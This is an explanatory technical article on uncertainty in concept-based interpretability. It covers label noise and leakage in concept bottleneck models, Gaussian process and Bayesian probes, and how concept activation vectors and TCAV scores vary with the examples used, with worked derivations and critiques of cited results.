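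Penaloza and colleagues propose a training loss called concept preference optimization (CPO). For each image, CPO samples a yes-or-no guess for a concept from the model and updates the model only if the guess differs from the label. Let π be the probability that the model gives to the label. The usual loss has a gradient of size 1 − π with respect to the logit. Under CPO, the guess differs from the label with probability 1 − π, so the average size of the gradient is (1 − π)². Labels that the model already gives a high probability therefore have less influence on training, and the total gradient from wrong labels is smaller.

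In their tests, CPO models became more uncertain when a block hid the bird, often reaching the maximum when it hid the concept completely. The advantage over the ordinary model was modest overall, but the increase was spread over more concepts. They argue that CPO learns the probability distribution of the concepts directly. Their own formula for the average force suggests otherwise. If a share q of the labels for similar images is positive, the upward and downward pushes balance when q(1 − p)² = (1 − q)p², which gives:

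p / (1 − p) = √(q / (1 − q))

A concept with q = 0.9 therefore gets p = 0.75, and one with q = 0.99 gets about 0.91. CPO pulls every probability towards 0.5, which would help explain why Penaloza and colleagues saw higher uncertainty for most concepts. The resulting probabilities are too close to 0.5, but the order of the concepts is unchanged, so a person can still use the scores to decide what to check first.

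### Wrong labels

Random errors in the labels also pull probabilities towards 0.5. If annotators flip a share γ of the labels at random, the share of positive labels changes from q to γ + (1 − 2γ)q. With γ = 0.2, a clearly visible concept gets 0.8 and a clearly absent one gets 0.2, so the variance makes clear images look ambiguous. With unlimited data, a cut-off of 0.5 would still separate present concepts from absent ones. Real data sets have few examples per species, which makes the narrower gap harder to detect.

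Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect by flipping concept labels in CUB before training.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The loss in concept accuracy is concentrated in a minority of concepts. About 23 percent of concepts lost more accuracy than the average, and at 40 percent noise the model got only 40 percent of these right, compared with 99 percent of the rest. Defaulting to "absent", the more common answer, for concepts that were present would explain why the model did worse than chance. The last column shows that noise also harms the label predictor, which no longer predicts the right species even when given all the correct concepts.

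Park and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, is a training method that looks for network weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. It raised species accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 percent at 20 percent noise, but also from 74.3 to 79.0 percent with clean labels, so most of the benefit may have little to do with noise. In the second, a person corrects the most uncertain concepts first, because those are often the ones that noise has damaged.

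Concept labels increasingly come from language models, which make errors. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) estimate how reliable each of these labels is and account for this in training.

Penaloza and colleagues found much smaller losses in species accuracy. When they altered 40 percent of the concept groups in CUB by swapping related labels, such as brown and red wings, an ordinary model still named 68 percent of species correctly, and CPO raised this to 78 percent. (ProbCBM's performance fell sharply in their tests with random flips, although Kim and colleagues had hoped that modelling uncertainty would make it less dependent on correct labels.) But the ordinary model's concept predictions had become poor. It ranked an image with a concept above one without it only 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The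 concept values probably also carried other information about the species, since such weak concept predictions seem insufficient to identify two thirds of the birds. Joint training makes this possible because the species labels help train the encoder.

### Leakage

Suppose two species both always have blue wings. A model that scores both at nearly 1 for "blue wing" can't use this concept to separate them. But another model could score the first species at 0.90 and the second at 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.5, every concept prediction is still right, and the label predictor can tell the species apart by checking whether the score exceeds 0.95. This is task leakage, because the score contains more information about the species than the true concept does.

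The two scores add an average of 0.058 to the concept loss, but they reduce the label loss by 0.693 because the model can identify the species instead of guessing between two. Joint training therefore favors them unless the researcher weights the concept loss at least twelve times as heavily as the label loss. The 0.90 is then no longer the probability of a blue wing, since every bird with that score has one. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) makes the general point that a value cannot be read as the probability that a concept is present if it encodes more than the concept's presence.

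Espinosa Zarlenga also describes inter-concept leakage, in which a predicted concept carries more information about another concept than its true value does:

I(Ĉ_i ; C_j) > I(C_i ; C_j)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and Ĉ_i is the model's representation of concept C_i.

These definitions also count some calibrated probabilities as leakage. For example, if half the birds in each of two species have a blue wing, the true concept reveals nothing about the species. But if the wing is always visible in photographs of the first species and never in photographs of the second, a perfectly calibrated model outputs 0 or 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so its score identifies the species every time. A leakage measure alone therefore can't show whether a score has stopped being a probability. That also requires comparing the scores with the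 labels of individual photographs.

This makes one result for ProbCBM harder to interpret. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four types of model, and ProbCBM scored highest on both. Its task leakage was 0.108, against 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and its inter-concept leakage was 0.041 against 0.012. The comparison used a single training run. Some of the measured leakage could be real uncertainty about the concepts, but ProbCBM also passes every coordinate of its sampled points to the label predictor, and these can carry a lot of other information. Kim and colleagues themselves list leakage as an unsolved problem. An energy-based model scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score doesn't mean that a model relies on its concepts.

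A more practical test comes from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The test ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then trains a simple classifier on only the least correlated ones. If the classifier does better with predicted values than with true ones, the predictions must contain extra information about the label. The test repeats this comparison with more and more concepts and averages the differences in performance.

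### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor, as hard concept bottleneck models do. In the blue-wing example, 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead draw each 0 or 1 at random with the predicted probability and average the label predictions over many draws, which preserves a little of the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. Rounding reduces accuracy, and hard predictions can still carry information that the annotations lack, as the Derm7pt ceiling showed. Another option is independent training, in which the label predictor learns from the annotated concepts and so can't learn to exploit patterns in the encoder's predictions.

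Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared these options on CUB. A jointly trained soft model named 70.8 percent of species. Rounding reduced this to 65.0 percent, and independent training to 63.9 percent. Their own remedy keeps the soft values but penalizes the total amount of information about the image that they carry. With X for the image, Z for the representation, C for the concepts and Y for the label, training maximizes:

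I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Species accuracy on CUB rose from 70.8 to 72.7 percent for the soft joint model and from 71.8 to 74.1 percent for ProbCBM. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the effects were small and sometimes negative. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage. The accuracy gains are not evidence of reduced leakage, because leaked information also raises accuracy. The second term of the formula rewards information about the label whatever its source, so it can encourage the leakage that the penalty is meant to reduce.

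Espinosa Zarlenga would keep some leakage. Critics object that it makes corrections unpredictable, since overwriting a concept's value also erases any other information the value contained, and that it may spread accidental patterns that fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the second worry but considers it common to all neural networks. The first can be addressed by training the model to also minimize the label errors that remain when a person has supplied every concept. The model can then use leaked information until someone corrects it, after which it has to rely on the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if it harms neither accuracy nor corrections. A doctor could rely on such a model to respond sensibly when she enters "bone spurs", but the 0.7 it gave for bone spurs before her correction might still not be a probability.

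## A probability distribution over possible boundaries

In the table of ten drawings, three vessels are narrow and have no handle, and the judge called two of them cups. Suppose there had been 300 such vessels and the judge had called 200 of them cups. An ordinary probe would output 0.67 in both cases, although 300 drawings are much stronger evidence than three. Bayesian methods represent this difference in evidence by treating the true rate of cups, q, as unknown and giving a probability to each value it might have.

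Before seeing any drawings, we can treat every rate q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After we see c cups and n other vessels, the updated distribution, or posterior, is proportional to q^c · (1 − q)^n. This is the Beta(c + 1, n + 1) distribution.

| Drawings | Cups | Share | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
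| 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

With three drawings, there is still a 31 percent chance that fewer than half of such vessels are cups. With 300, the share of such vessels that are cups is very probably between 61 and 72 percent.

This calculation covers only vessels with the same description. Two photographs almost never have the same representation, so a probe has to generalize from examples at some points to other points. It can do so with a probability distribution over whole classifiers, and therefore over boundaries.

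### From one rate to a whole boundary

Bayesian logistic regression applies the idea to a linear probe. The analyst first gives every possible list of weights a prior probability, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. Each labelled example then multiplies the probability of a list of weights by the probability that those weights gave to the label:

posterior(w, b) ∝ prior(w, b) · (product over the examples of the score that w and b give to the correct label)

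The posterior has no exact formula. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights and narrowest in the directions where changing the weights would worsen the fit most. Each set of weights drawn from this distribution gives a possible boundary. These boundaries lie close together where the examples constrain them and spread apart elsewhere.

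The analyst can also put probabilities on functions directly. In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. For linear functions, this is the same model as one that puts probabilities on the weights, and *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) calls the two descriptions the function-space and weight-space views.

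The first Bayesian probes compared representations. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, calculated the evidence for each pairing of a representation with a type of probe. The evidence is the probability that the pairing gave to the actual labels, averaged over its prior. A flexible model has higher evidence than a simple one only when it fits the data sufficiently better. For example, we can model the cup judgments as flips of a fair coin or of a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior. For a particular sequence of three judgments, two of them "cup", the fair coin has evidence 1/8 and the unknown coin 1/12. For a sequence of 300 judgments, 200 of them "cup", the unknown coin's evidence is more than a million times higher than the fair coin's.

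Some earlier studies had found that probes did as well on random representations as on trained ones. By the measure of Immer and colleagues, random representations never scored higher than trained ones on any of 28 language tasks. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measured how much a representation helps a Bayesian learner with a limited number of labels. With very few labels, the learner overfitted to the long activation vectors of the language model BERT and predicted worse than it did with no representation. Neither study used its distribution over probes to report how certain a prediction was for a particular input.

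### How a Gaussian process probe works

Wang and colleagues designed their probe to report that certainty. Let g(a) be the probability that an input with representation a has a positive label. Before any examples, the method gives g(a) the prior Beta(ε, ε) for every a. Setting ε to 1 makes this prior uniform. A smaller ε favours probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits concepts with clear labels, and a larger ε favours probabilities near 0.5.

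Another setting, s, determines how much each example counts. A positive label at a changes the distribution there to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s). In the cup example, ε and s were both 1, so a single cup would have raised the expected rate from 1/2 to 2/3. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and s = 5 in their main experiments, so one positive example raises the expected rate from 1/2 to 5.1/5.2, or about 0.98.

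To spread this evidence to other points, the method splits g(a) in two. We can write a Beta variable as t_α / (t_α + t_β), where t_α and t_β are independent positive quantities that work like amounts of evidence for and against the concept. The method approximates their logarithms, f_α and f_β, with normal distributions and makes each one a Gaussian process:

g(a) = σ(f_α(a) − f_β(a))

The approximation is rough when ε is small. Beta(0.1, 0.1) has 81 percent of its probability within 0.1 of 0 or 1, but the normal version has only 32 percent there. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting ε to get a closer match.

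The kernel measures the angle between two representations:

k(a, a′) = v · r(a, a′), where v = log(1 + 1/ε)

r(a, a′) = (a · a′ + 1) / (√(‖a‖² + 1) · √(‖a′‖² + 1))

Here r is the cosine of the angle between two representations after adding an extra coordinate equal to 1 to each. This coordinate serves the same purpose as the constant b in a linear probe. The cosine is 1 when the two representations are identical and 0 when the extended representations are at right angles. Every classifier in the resulting distribution has a flat boundary, like a linear probe.

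Labelled examples then change the mean and variance of each latent function by exact formulas, with no gradual training. For f_α they are:

new mean = μ + k(a, D) K⁻¹ (y − μ)

new variance = v − k(a, D) K⁻¹ k(D, a)

D is the set of examples, μ is the prior mean, and k(a, D) lists the kernel values between a and each example. K contains the kernel values between the examples, plus a noise term for each example. The list y has a high value for each positive example and the prior mean for each negative one. For f_β, the negative examples get the high value and the positive ones get the prior mean.

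The method reports three numbers for each input:

- The judged probability is the average of g(a).
- Alea is the average entropy of the label, −g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g). It runs from 0, when g is always 0 or 1, to 0.69, when g is always 0.5.
- Episteme is minus the entropy of the distribution of g(a), so it is high when the distribution is narrow. If g is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width d, episteme is −log d, which is 0 for the whole range and 2.3 for a tenth of it.

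Putting ε = 0.1 and s = 5 into these formulas gives the following values:

| Examples | Judged probability | Alea | Episteme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, or only at right angles to the input | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| One positive, r = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| One positive, r = 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| One positive, r = 1 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 3.15 |
| One positive and one negative, both r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

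An input unlike any example and an input with conflicting examples both get 0.50, but alea and episteme tell them apart.

### The olive and the rabbit

Wang and colleagues tried the probe on the two olive questions. For "fruit" it gave a judged probability of 57 percent, close to the 60 percent of people who call an olive a fruit, with an alea of 0.63 and an episteme of 2.3. On the same scale, the posterior for the cups has an episteme of 0.2 after three drawings and 2.2 after 300. (The fruit figures are probably averages over several photographs, since a single distribution that narrow around 57 percent would have an alea of 0.68.)

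For the made-up word "blicket", the judged probability was 91 percent, with an alea of 0.22 and an episteme of 0.49. In the original story, a person who had seen one olive in a martini glass was only 60 percent sure. Wang and colleagues also call it irrational for a probe to output a probability near 0 or 1 when its episteme is low, and 91 percent seems to break that rule.

The blicket's judged probability of 0.91 and episteme of 0.49 can't both be right under the paper's definitions. If g averages 0.91, it can't be spread out very far, because there is little room between 0.91 and the maximum of 1. The most spread-out distribution with this average falls off exponentially from 1 and has an episteme of −1 − log 0.09, so the episteme must be at least about 1.4. With an episteme of 0.49, the judged probability could be at most 0.77. The same limit applies to averages over several photographs.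 One of the two figures must come from another calculation or be a mistake, and it is more likely the episteme. In the table above, a single example with r = 0.7 gives exactly the reported 0.91 and 0.22, with an episteme of 1.53.

This limit also makes the rule less useful than it looks, because an extreme probability always comes with a fairly high episteme, however few examples support it. Wang and colleagues give an example with rabbit photographs and CoCa, a network trained on images and text. After one positive photograph, the judged probability that another rabbit is positive is 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowers it to 0.6. The probability then rises again if a second rabbit is positive, and falls to 0.37 if that rabbit is negative.

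A judged probability of 0.96 implies an episteme of at least 2.2, as much as 300 drawings gave for the cups. Yet one photograph can't settle whether the concept is "rabbit", "mammal" or "brown". With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the method treats labels as nearly always clear and counts one example as five, which is enough to produce this confidence. The variance of f_α − f_β better reflects how little evidence there is, since one example with r = 0.7 reduces it only from 4.8 to 3.1.

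### Tests with coloured shapes

The main experiments use 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of one object in a room. Wang and colleagues trained three image networks on these pictures. The first learned to distinguish 64 combinations of shape, size and colours, the second learned only shape and size, and the third learned only whether the floor, wall and object had warm or cool colours. The researchers then probed all three networks for colour and for shape and size.

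The Gaussian process probe ranked images about as well as an ordinary linear probe, and ten examples could be enough for the colour concepts. Both probes detected colour information in the network trained on shape and size, presumably because separating the object from its background requires colour. The network trained on colour contained much less information about shape and size. So far the Gaussian process probe had no advantage, since the linear probe would have led to the same conclusions.

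The advantage appeared when labels were unreliable. Wang and colleagues took the colour concepts in the first network and kept each positive label with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, changing the rest to negative. A good probe should output roughly that probability for a positive image. For comparison, they trained 100 linear probes on random resamples of the same examples and treated the spread of their predictions as a distribution. (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, do something similar for language models, with 1,000 resampled probes per concept.)

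When half of the positive labels had changed, the Gaussian process probe's predictions clustered around 0.5 as the number of examples grew. With eight or more examples, the resampled probes gave about half of the positive images a probability above 0.8 and the rest a probability below 0.2, so almost every individual prediction was wrong even though the average was right. The resampled probes were also more certain with two examples than with more. A likely reason is that each linear probe fitted the noise. A representation has far more dimensions than there were examples, so a flat boundary can separate even randomly labelled points.

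This is good evidence that the Gaussian process probe can recover a rate of label noise. But each label in the test came from an independent coin toss, which is exactly what the method assumes. The comparison may also depend on how strongly the linear probes penalized large weights, since a stronger penalty would have pulled their predictions towards 0.5.

When only a quarter of the positive labels were kept, the Gaussian process probe still ranked positive images above negative ones almost perfectly. Its accuracy was only about 50 percent, because it gave most positive images a probability below 0.5. Those probabilities correctly predicted the labels but not the colours in the images, which hadn't changed.

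Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probe could detect inputs unlike its examples. They mixed ordinary images with images of random noise and used the variance of f_α − f_β to separate them, both for 3D Shapes and for ten pairs of animal categories, such as dogs and cats, in the image collection ImageNet. The probe matched the best of four other methods on most tasks. But random noise is easy to distinguish from ordinary images, and this test doesn't establish whether a probe trained on dogs and cats would assign high uncertainty to a fox.

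*Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (2025) uses the same kind of uncertainty to choose which examples to label. It fits a Gaussian process classifier to a network's representations to attribute failures in aligning three-dimensional scans to noise, a poor starting position or too little overlap. The variance is high where the classifier was trained on few similar scans, and people then label a varied selection of the high-variance scans.

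### What the method takes for granted

The posterior describes boundaries in one fixed representation. If a network records only handle and width, a probe given a thousand wide vessels with handles, half of them labelled as cups, would output a judged probability of 0.5 with high alea and high episteme. This means high confidence that the label is as random as a coin toss. But what counts as aleatoric depends on the recorded features, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also points out, and whether a vessel has a saucer might determine its label. Another training run might produce an encoder that records saucers, and no number of labels for the first encoder would reveal this.

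*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2026) partly relaxes the assumption by putting an approximate posterior over the last layers of networks such as CLIP, which compare images with text descriptions. It uses this posterior to calculate how uncertain each comparison is, without further training. The earlier layers stay fixed, and the posterior still starts from a single trained network.

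The kernel is another assumption. It ignores nearly everything about a representation except its direction. If a representation points the same way as an example but is a hundred times as long, r can still be 0.95, and the probe will be almost as confident about it as about the example. If a representation points in nearly the opposite direction, with r = −0.8, a single positive example gives it a judged probability of 0.06. The probe then gives the concept's absence the same probability it would give its presence at r = 0.8. The prior stays unchanged only for representations at right angles to the examples. Linear classifiers work this way, but as a result a strange input can get a confident answer. Training also shapes the angles, so people may not find two inputs alike even when the angle between their representations is small.

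The kernel is also the same for every concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compared probes for three properties of conversations with a language model: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the model followed the user's instruction. Within one kind of conversation, the probes learned about equally fast. Examples from other kinds of conversation helped the high-stakes probe almost as much as examples from the same kind, but they helped the harm probe less and the instruction probe least. With the same settings, a Gaussian process probe would reduce its variance by nearly the same amount for all three properties, because the variance depends on where the examples lie and very little on their labels. It would therefore be overconfident about instructions or too cautious about high stakes.

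Alea measures how unpredictable the labels are given the representation, whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues describe it as showing how fuzzy a concept is to the network, but their own experiment with changed labels counts against this. The network had learned warm and cool colours from clean labels and separated them almost perfectly, yet alea rose when they added noise only to the probe's labels.

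### The probe's uncertainty and the network's

A probe with few labels is uncertain about the boundary even if the network separates the concept perfectly. More labels remove this uncertainty without changing the network. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much of a probe's error comes from a shortage of labels and how much remains with plenty. They trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. One task was to tell true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", from versions with a false answer. They define error as the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example below a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For models in the Qwen2.5 family, the error on this task roughly follows:

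E(N, D) = F(N) + (0.5 − F(N)) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. F(N) is the floor that the error approaches as labels accumulate, and the other term is the part that more labels would remove. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.10. The formula predicts an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, mostly due to the shortage of labels, and 0.10 with 100,000 labels, almost all of which is the floor. After a million labels, the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had an error of 0.056, compared with 0.18 for the smallest.

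The floor depends on the type of probe as well as on the network, so a better probe might lower it. Still, the floor creates a problem for alea. Whether Bruce Darnell served in the army has a definite answer. If the representation doesn't contain that answer, a Gaussian process probe with plenty of labels should output a probability near 0.5 with high alea and high episteme, just as it would for an olive. Missing knowledge in the network would then look like fuzziness in the concept "true statement".

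Researchers can investigate what a network is uncertain about by testing how it responds to new information. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a small language model on two kinds of artificial question, each marked by its first digit. One kind had fixed answers that the model might not have learned, and the other had answers drawn at random each time. When a prompt included an answer to the same question, the model changed its prediction for questions with fixed answers but not for random ones. It had learned to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The first digit made the two kinds of question easy to tell apart, but ordinary questions have no such marker.

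*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models a network's belief in a concept as posterior odds. Examples in the prompt can shift these odds, and so can steering, in which a researcher changes the activations directly. The odds differ from a probe's posterior, which represents the researcher's uncertainty about where the boundary lies. A researcher could be very unsure of the boundary when the network's odds strongly favor the concept, or confident about it when the odds are close to even.

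A probe's confidence can also stay high as its accuracy falls. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this often happened when probes trained on one ethical framework were tested on others. The paper attributes this to features that the frameworks share, and warns that the probes' confidence doesn't directly measure the network's own uncertainty. But conflicts between the probes did predict how much the model's answers varied, so the probes' confidence may be partly related to the network's behaviour.

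Some probes are trained to detect the network's own uncertainty. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) deliberately made a model ignorant, by removing knowledge or disabling random units, and trained probes to recognize that ignorance. These probes beat an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained on ambiguous questions did so in only 8. This suggests that ignorance and ambiguity produce partly different activations.

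### Later probes of language models

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used Bayesian linear regression to predict whether a language model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. For each layer, they fitted two regressions that predict its activations from those of the previous layer, one using questions the model got right and the other using questions it got wrong. For a new question, they compared how well the two regressions predicted each layer's activations and combined the results into one score.

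The table shows how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one for two of the four models.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's probability for its chosen answer | 0.650 | 0.809 |
| Activations without the regressions | 0.829 | 0.811 |
| Bayesian regressions | 0.829 | 0.812 |

Most of the gain for Qwen came from using activations at all, and the Bayesian step added almost nothing. That isn't surprising, because a posterior based on nearly 100,000 training questions is narrow and differs little from a single best fit. For open-ended questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues dropped the regressions to save computation and trained a sparse probe directly on the activations. This probe beat the rival methods on all four models. Their study tests a score for correct answers and doesn't produce a distribution over the boundary of a concept.

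Bayesian methods have more to offer when examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied ordinary probes in this setting in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Their motivating example was a monitor for rare misbehaviour, where a developer might have three confirmed cases and thousands of harmless ones. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with 1,750 negative examples for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers. For the five best types of probe, using all the negative examples instead of only as many as there were positive ones improved the ranking score by about 0.05 on both tasks. The benefit nearly disappeared with 50 or more positive examples.

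Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positive examples with generated messages helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical, which would also make a Bayesian probe too certain if it counted each one as independent evidence.

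These results are averages over several random selections of examples. A developer with three real cases has only one selection, and she can't tell from an average whether her own probe is good. A posterior over boundaries is meant to help her judge this, but Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test one.

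## How much concept vectors vary with the examples used

We can test how much a probe depends on its examples by retraining it on different ones. This dependence matters for concept activation vectors (CAVs) because researchers use them to make claims about why a network makes its predictions, and some of the examples used to train each vector are usually chosen at random.

### From examples to a claim about zebras

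Been Kim and colleagues introduced the standard method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in 2018. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter to an image network's recognition of zebras. She collects n pictures that clearly show stripes and draws N random pictures from the training set. She then trains a linear probe to separate the two groups and takes its weights as the concept activation vector (CAV) v, which points towards the striped pictures.

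Next she takes pictures of zebras and calculates how the network's zebra logit would change if each representation moved slightly in the direction v. For a picture x with representation a:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here h is the rest of the network, which turns the representation into the zebra logit. The gradient ∇h(a) gives how fast that logit rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means moving the representation towards "striped" nearly always raises the zebra logit, a score near 0 means it rarely does, and 0.5 means there is no consistent effect.

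Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score shows whether the prediction responds to the stripe direction. But the direction changes with the random set used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that one run may give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5. The original remedy was to repeat the procedure with several random sets, average the scores and apply a significance test, but there was no theory of how many sets or pictures were enough.

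### Why the variance falls as 1/N

Wenkmann and Garreau measure a vector's variability by adding up the variances of its coordinates over different random draws. The simplest CAV is the difference of means, which subtracts the average representation of the random pictures from that of the striped ones. If the striped pictures stay the same, only the random average varies. Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N, so:

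variability of v = T / N

T is the total variance of the activations over random pictures. Doubling N halves the variability, and reducing the typical error (the standard deviation) to a tenth takes a hundred times as many pictures.

Logistic regression, the linear probe described at the start, has no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the vector v_N converges to some limit v_∞ as N grows, that the random pictures surround the average striped picture in every direction, and that extreme activations are rare enough. At the best-fitting weights, the slope of the training objective is zero. Near the limit this slope changes almost linearly, which gives:

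v_N − v_∞ ≈ −H⁻¹ · (average over the random pictures of W_j (z_j − z*))

Here z_j is the representation of random picture j, x̄ is the average striped representation, W_j = e^(v_∞ · (z_j − x̄)) is a weight, z* is the weighted average of the random representations, and H is a fixed matrix that describes how sharply the objective curves. The terms have mean zero, so by the central limit theorem the error is approximately normal, and its variance again falls as 1/N. The weight W_j grows exponentially the further z_j lies towards the striped side, so a few random pictures that resemble striped ones can dominate the average.

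The equations for the limit also show that, once N is very large, the striped pictures affect the vector's direction only through their average and their number, so the direction doesn't depend on where exactly the striped pictures stop. The probe's constant keeps falling, by about 2.3 each time N grows tenfold, which moves the boundary further into the striped side until every striped picture is on the wrong side of it. TCAV doesn't use the constant, but a researcher who wants the concept boundary itself would have to fix its position some other way, for example by giving the two groups equal total weight in training.

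The theorem also holds the striped pictures fixed, although another researcher would have collected different ones. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat both groups as random. For the difference of means, the variability is then:

T_random / N + T_concept / n

In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, a concept has about 50 examples on average. If both values of T are 1 and n is 50, the variability is 0.040 with 50 random pictures, 0.022 with 500 and 0.0202 with 5,000. Beyond a few hundred random pictures, nearly all the remaining variability comes from the choice of striped pictures. Consistent with this, Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets also made the vectors more stable.

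### What the experiments found

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rule on image networks, a network that predicts income from census records, language models reading film reviews, and models that combine images with text. They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors for each value, and repeated everything ten times. They report that variability fell roughly as 1/N in all of these models. They also found that the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of regularization affected the amount of variability more than the rate at which it fell with N.

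Their fitted curves are less uniform than this suggests. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is a part that does not shrink. For one layer of the image network ResNet-50, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", the curves give these values:

| Type of classifier | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.735 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
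| Linear support vector machine | 0.789 | 0.518 | 0.498 |

If variability were proportional to 1/N, it would fall by a factor of 30 between the first column and the last. It falls by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, which is fairly close, but by a factor of only 7 for logistic regression. For the support vector machine, also a linear classifier and the default in the original TCAV software, adding random pictures reduces variability by little more than a third. Variability might fall further with more data, because the theorem applies to very large N and 300 pictures are fewer than the activations in such a layer.

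For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as is feasible. They also cite an estimate that this method runs about 46 times faster than logistic regression. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of a single run's score often stopped falling as the number of random examples grew.

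### A stable vector can give an unstable score

The TCAV score depends on the sign of S(x), which can change when the concept vector changes only slightly. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 1) for four zebra pictures and (1, −1) for another six. Two random sets give the vectors (0.71, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.71), which are less than one degree apart. For the first four pictures, S(x) is 1.41 with either vector. For the other six, it is 0.01 with the first vector and −0.01 with the second, so the TCAV score drops from 1.0 to 0.4. Testing more zebra pictures would not average out this error, because every picture uses the same vector.

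Schnoor and colleagues model S(x) for a given picture as normally distributed around a true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. The chance of a positive sign is then Φ(√N · μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 0, the chance is 50 percent however large N becomes. If σ is 1 and μ is 0.02, it rises from 58 percent with 100 examples to 98 percent with 10,000. The sign therefore stabilises eventually for every picture except those with μ exactly 0, but it can take a very large number of examples when μ is small relative to σ.

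Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau in their TCAV scores largely to such borderline inputs. Their curves suggest that it is also partly due to concept vectors that had not yet stabilized. At one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, the fitted standard deviation of the score at N = 300 is 0.15 with logistic regression and 0.04 with the difference of means. The difference-of-means curve has almost no plateau, and the vectors from that method were also about ten times less variable. The two methods could leave different inputs on the borderline, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

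### Replacing the vote with a probability

Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one. They estimate τ(x), the standard deviation of S(x) over different draws of the examples, from the covariance of the vector. The new score, α-TCAV, is the average over the class of:

Φ(κ · S(x) / τ(x))

The constant κ sets how sharp the vote is, and a very large κ gives ordinary TCAV. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the observed derivative and a flat prior. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals the expected score from averaging s separate runs.

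In the zebra example, suppose that each coordinate of the vector varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then τ is 0.014 for every picture, and the scores are:

| Score | First vector | Second vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
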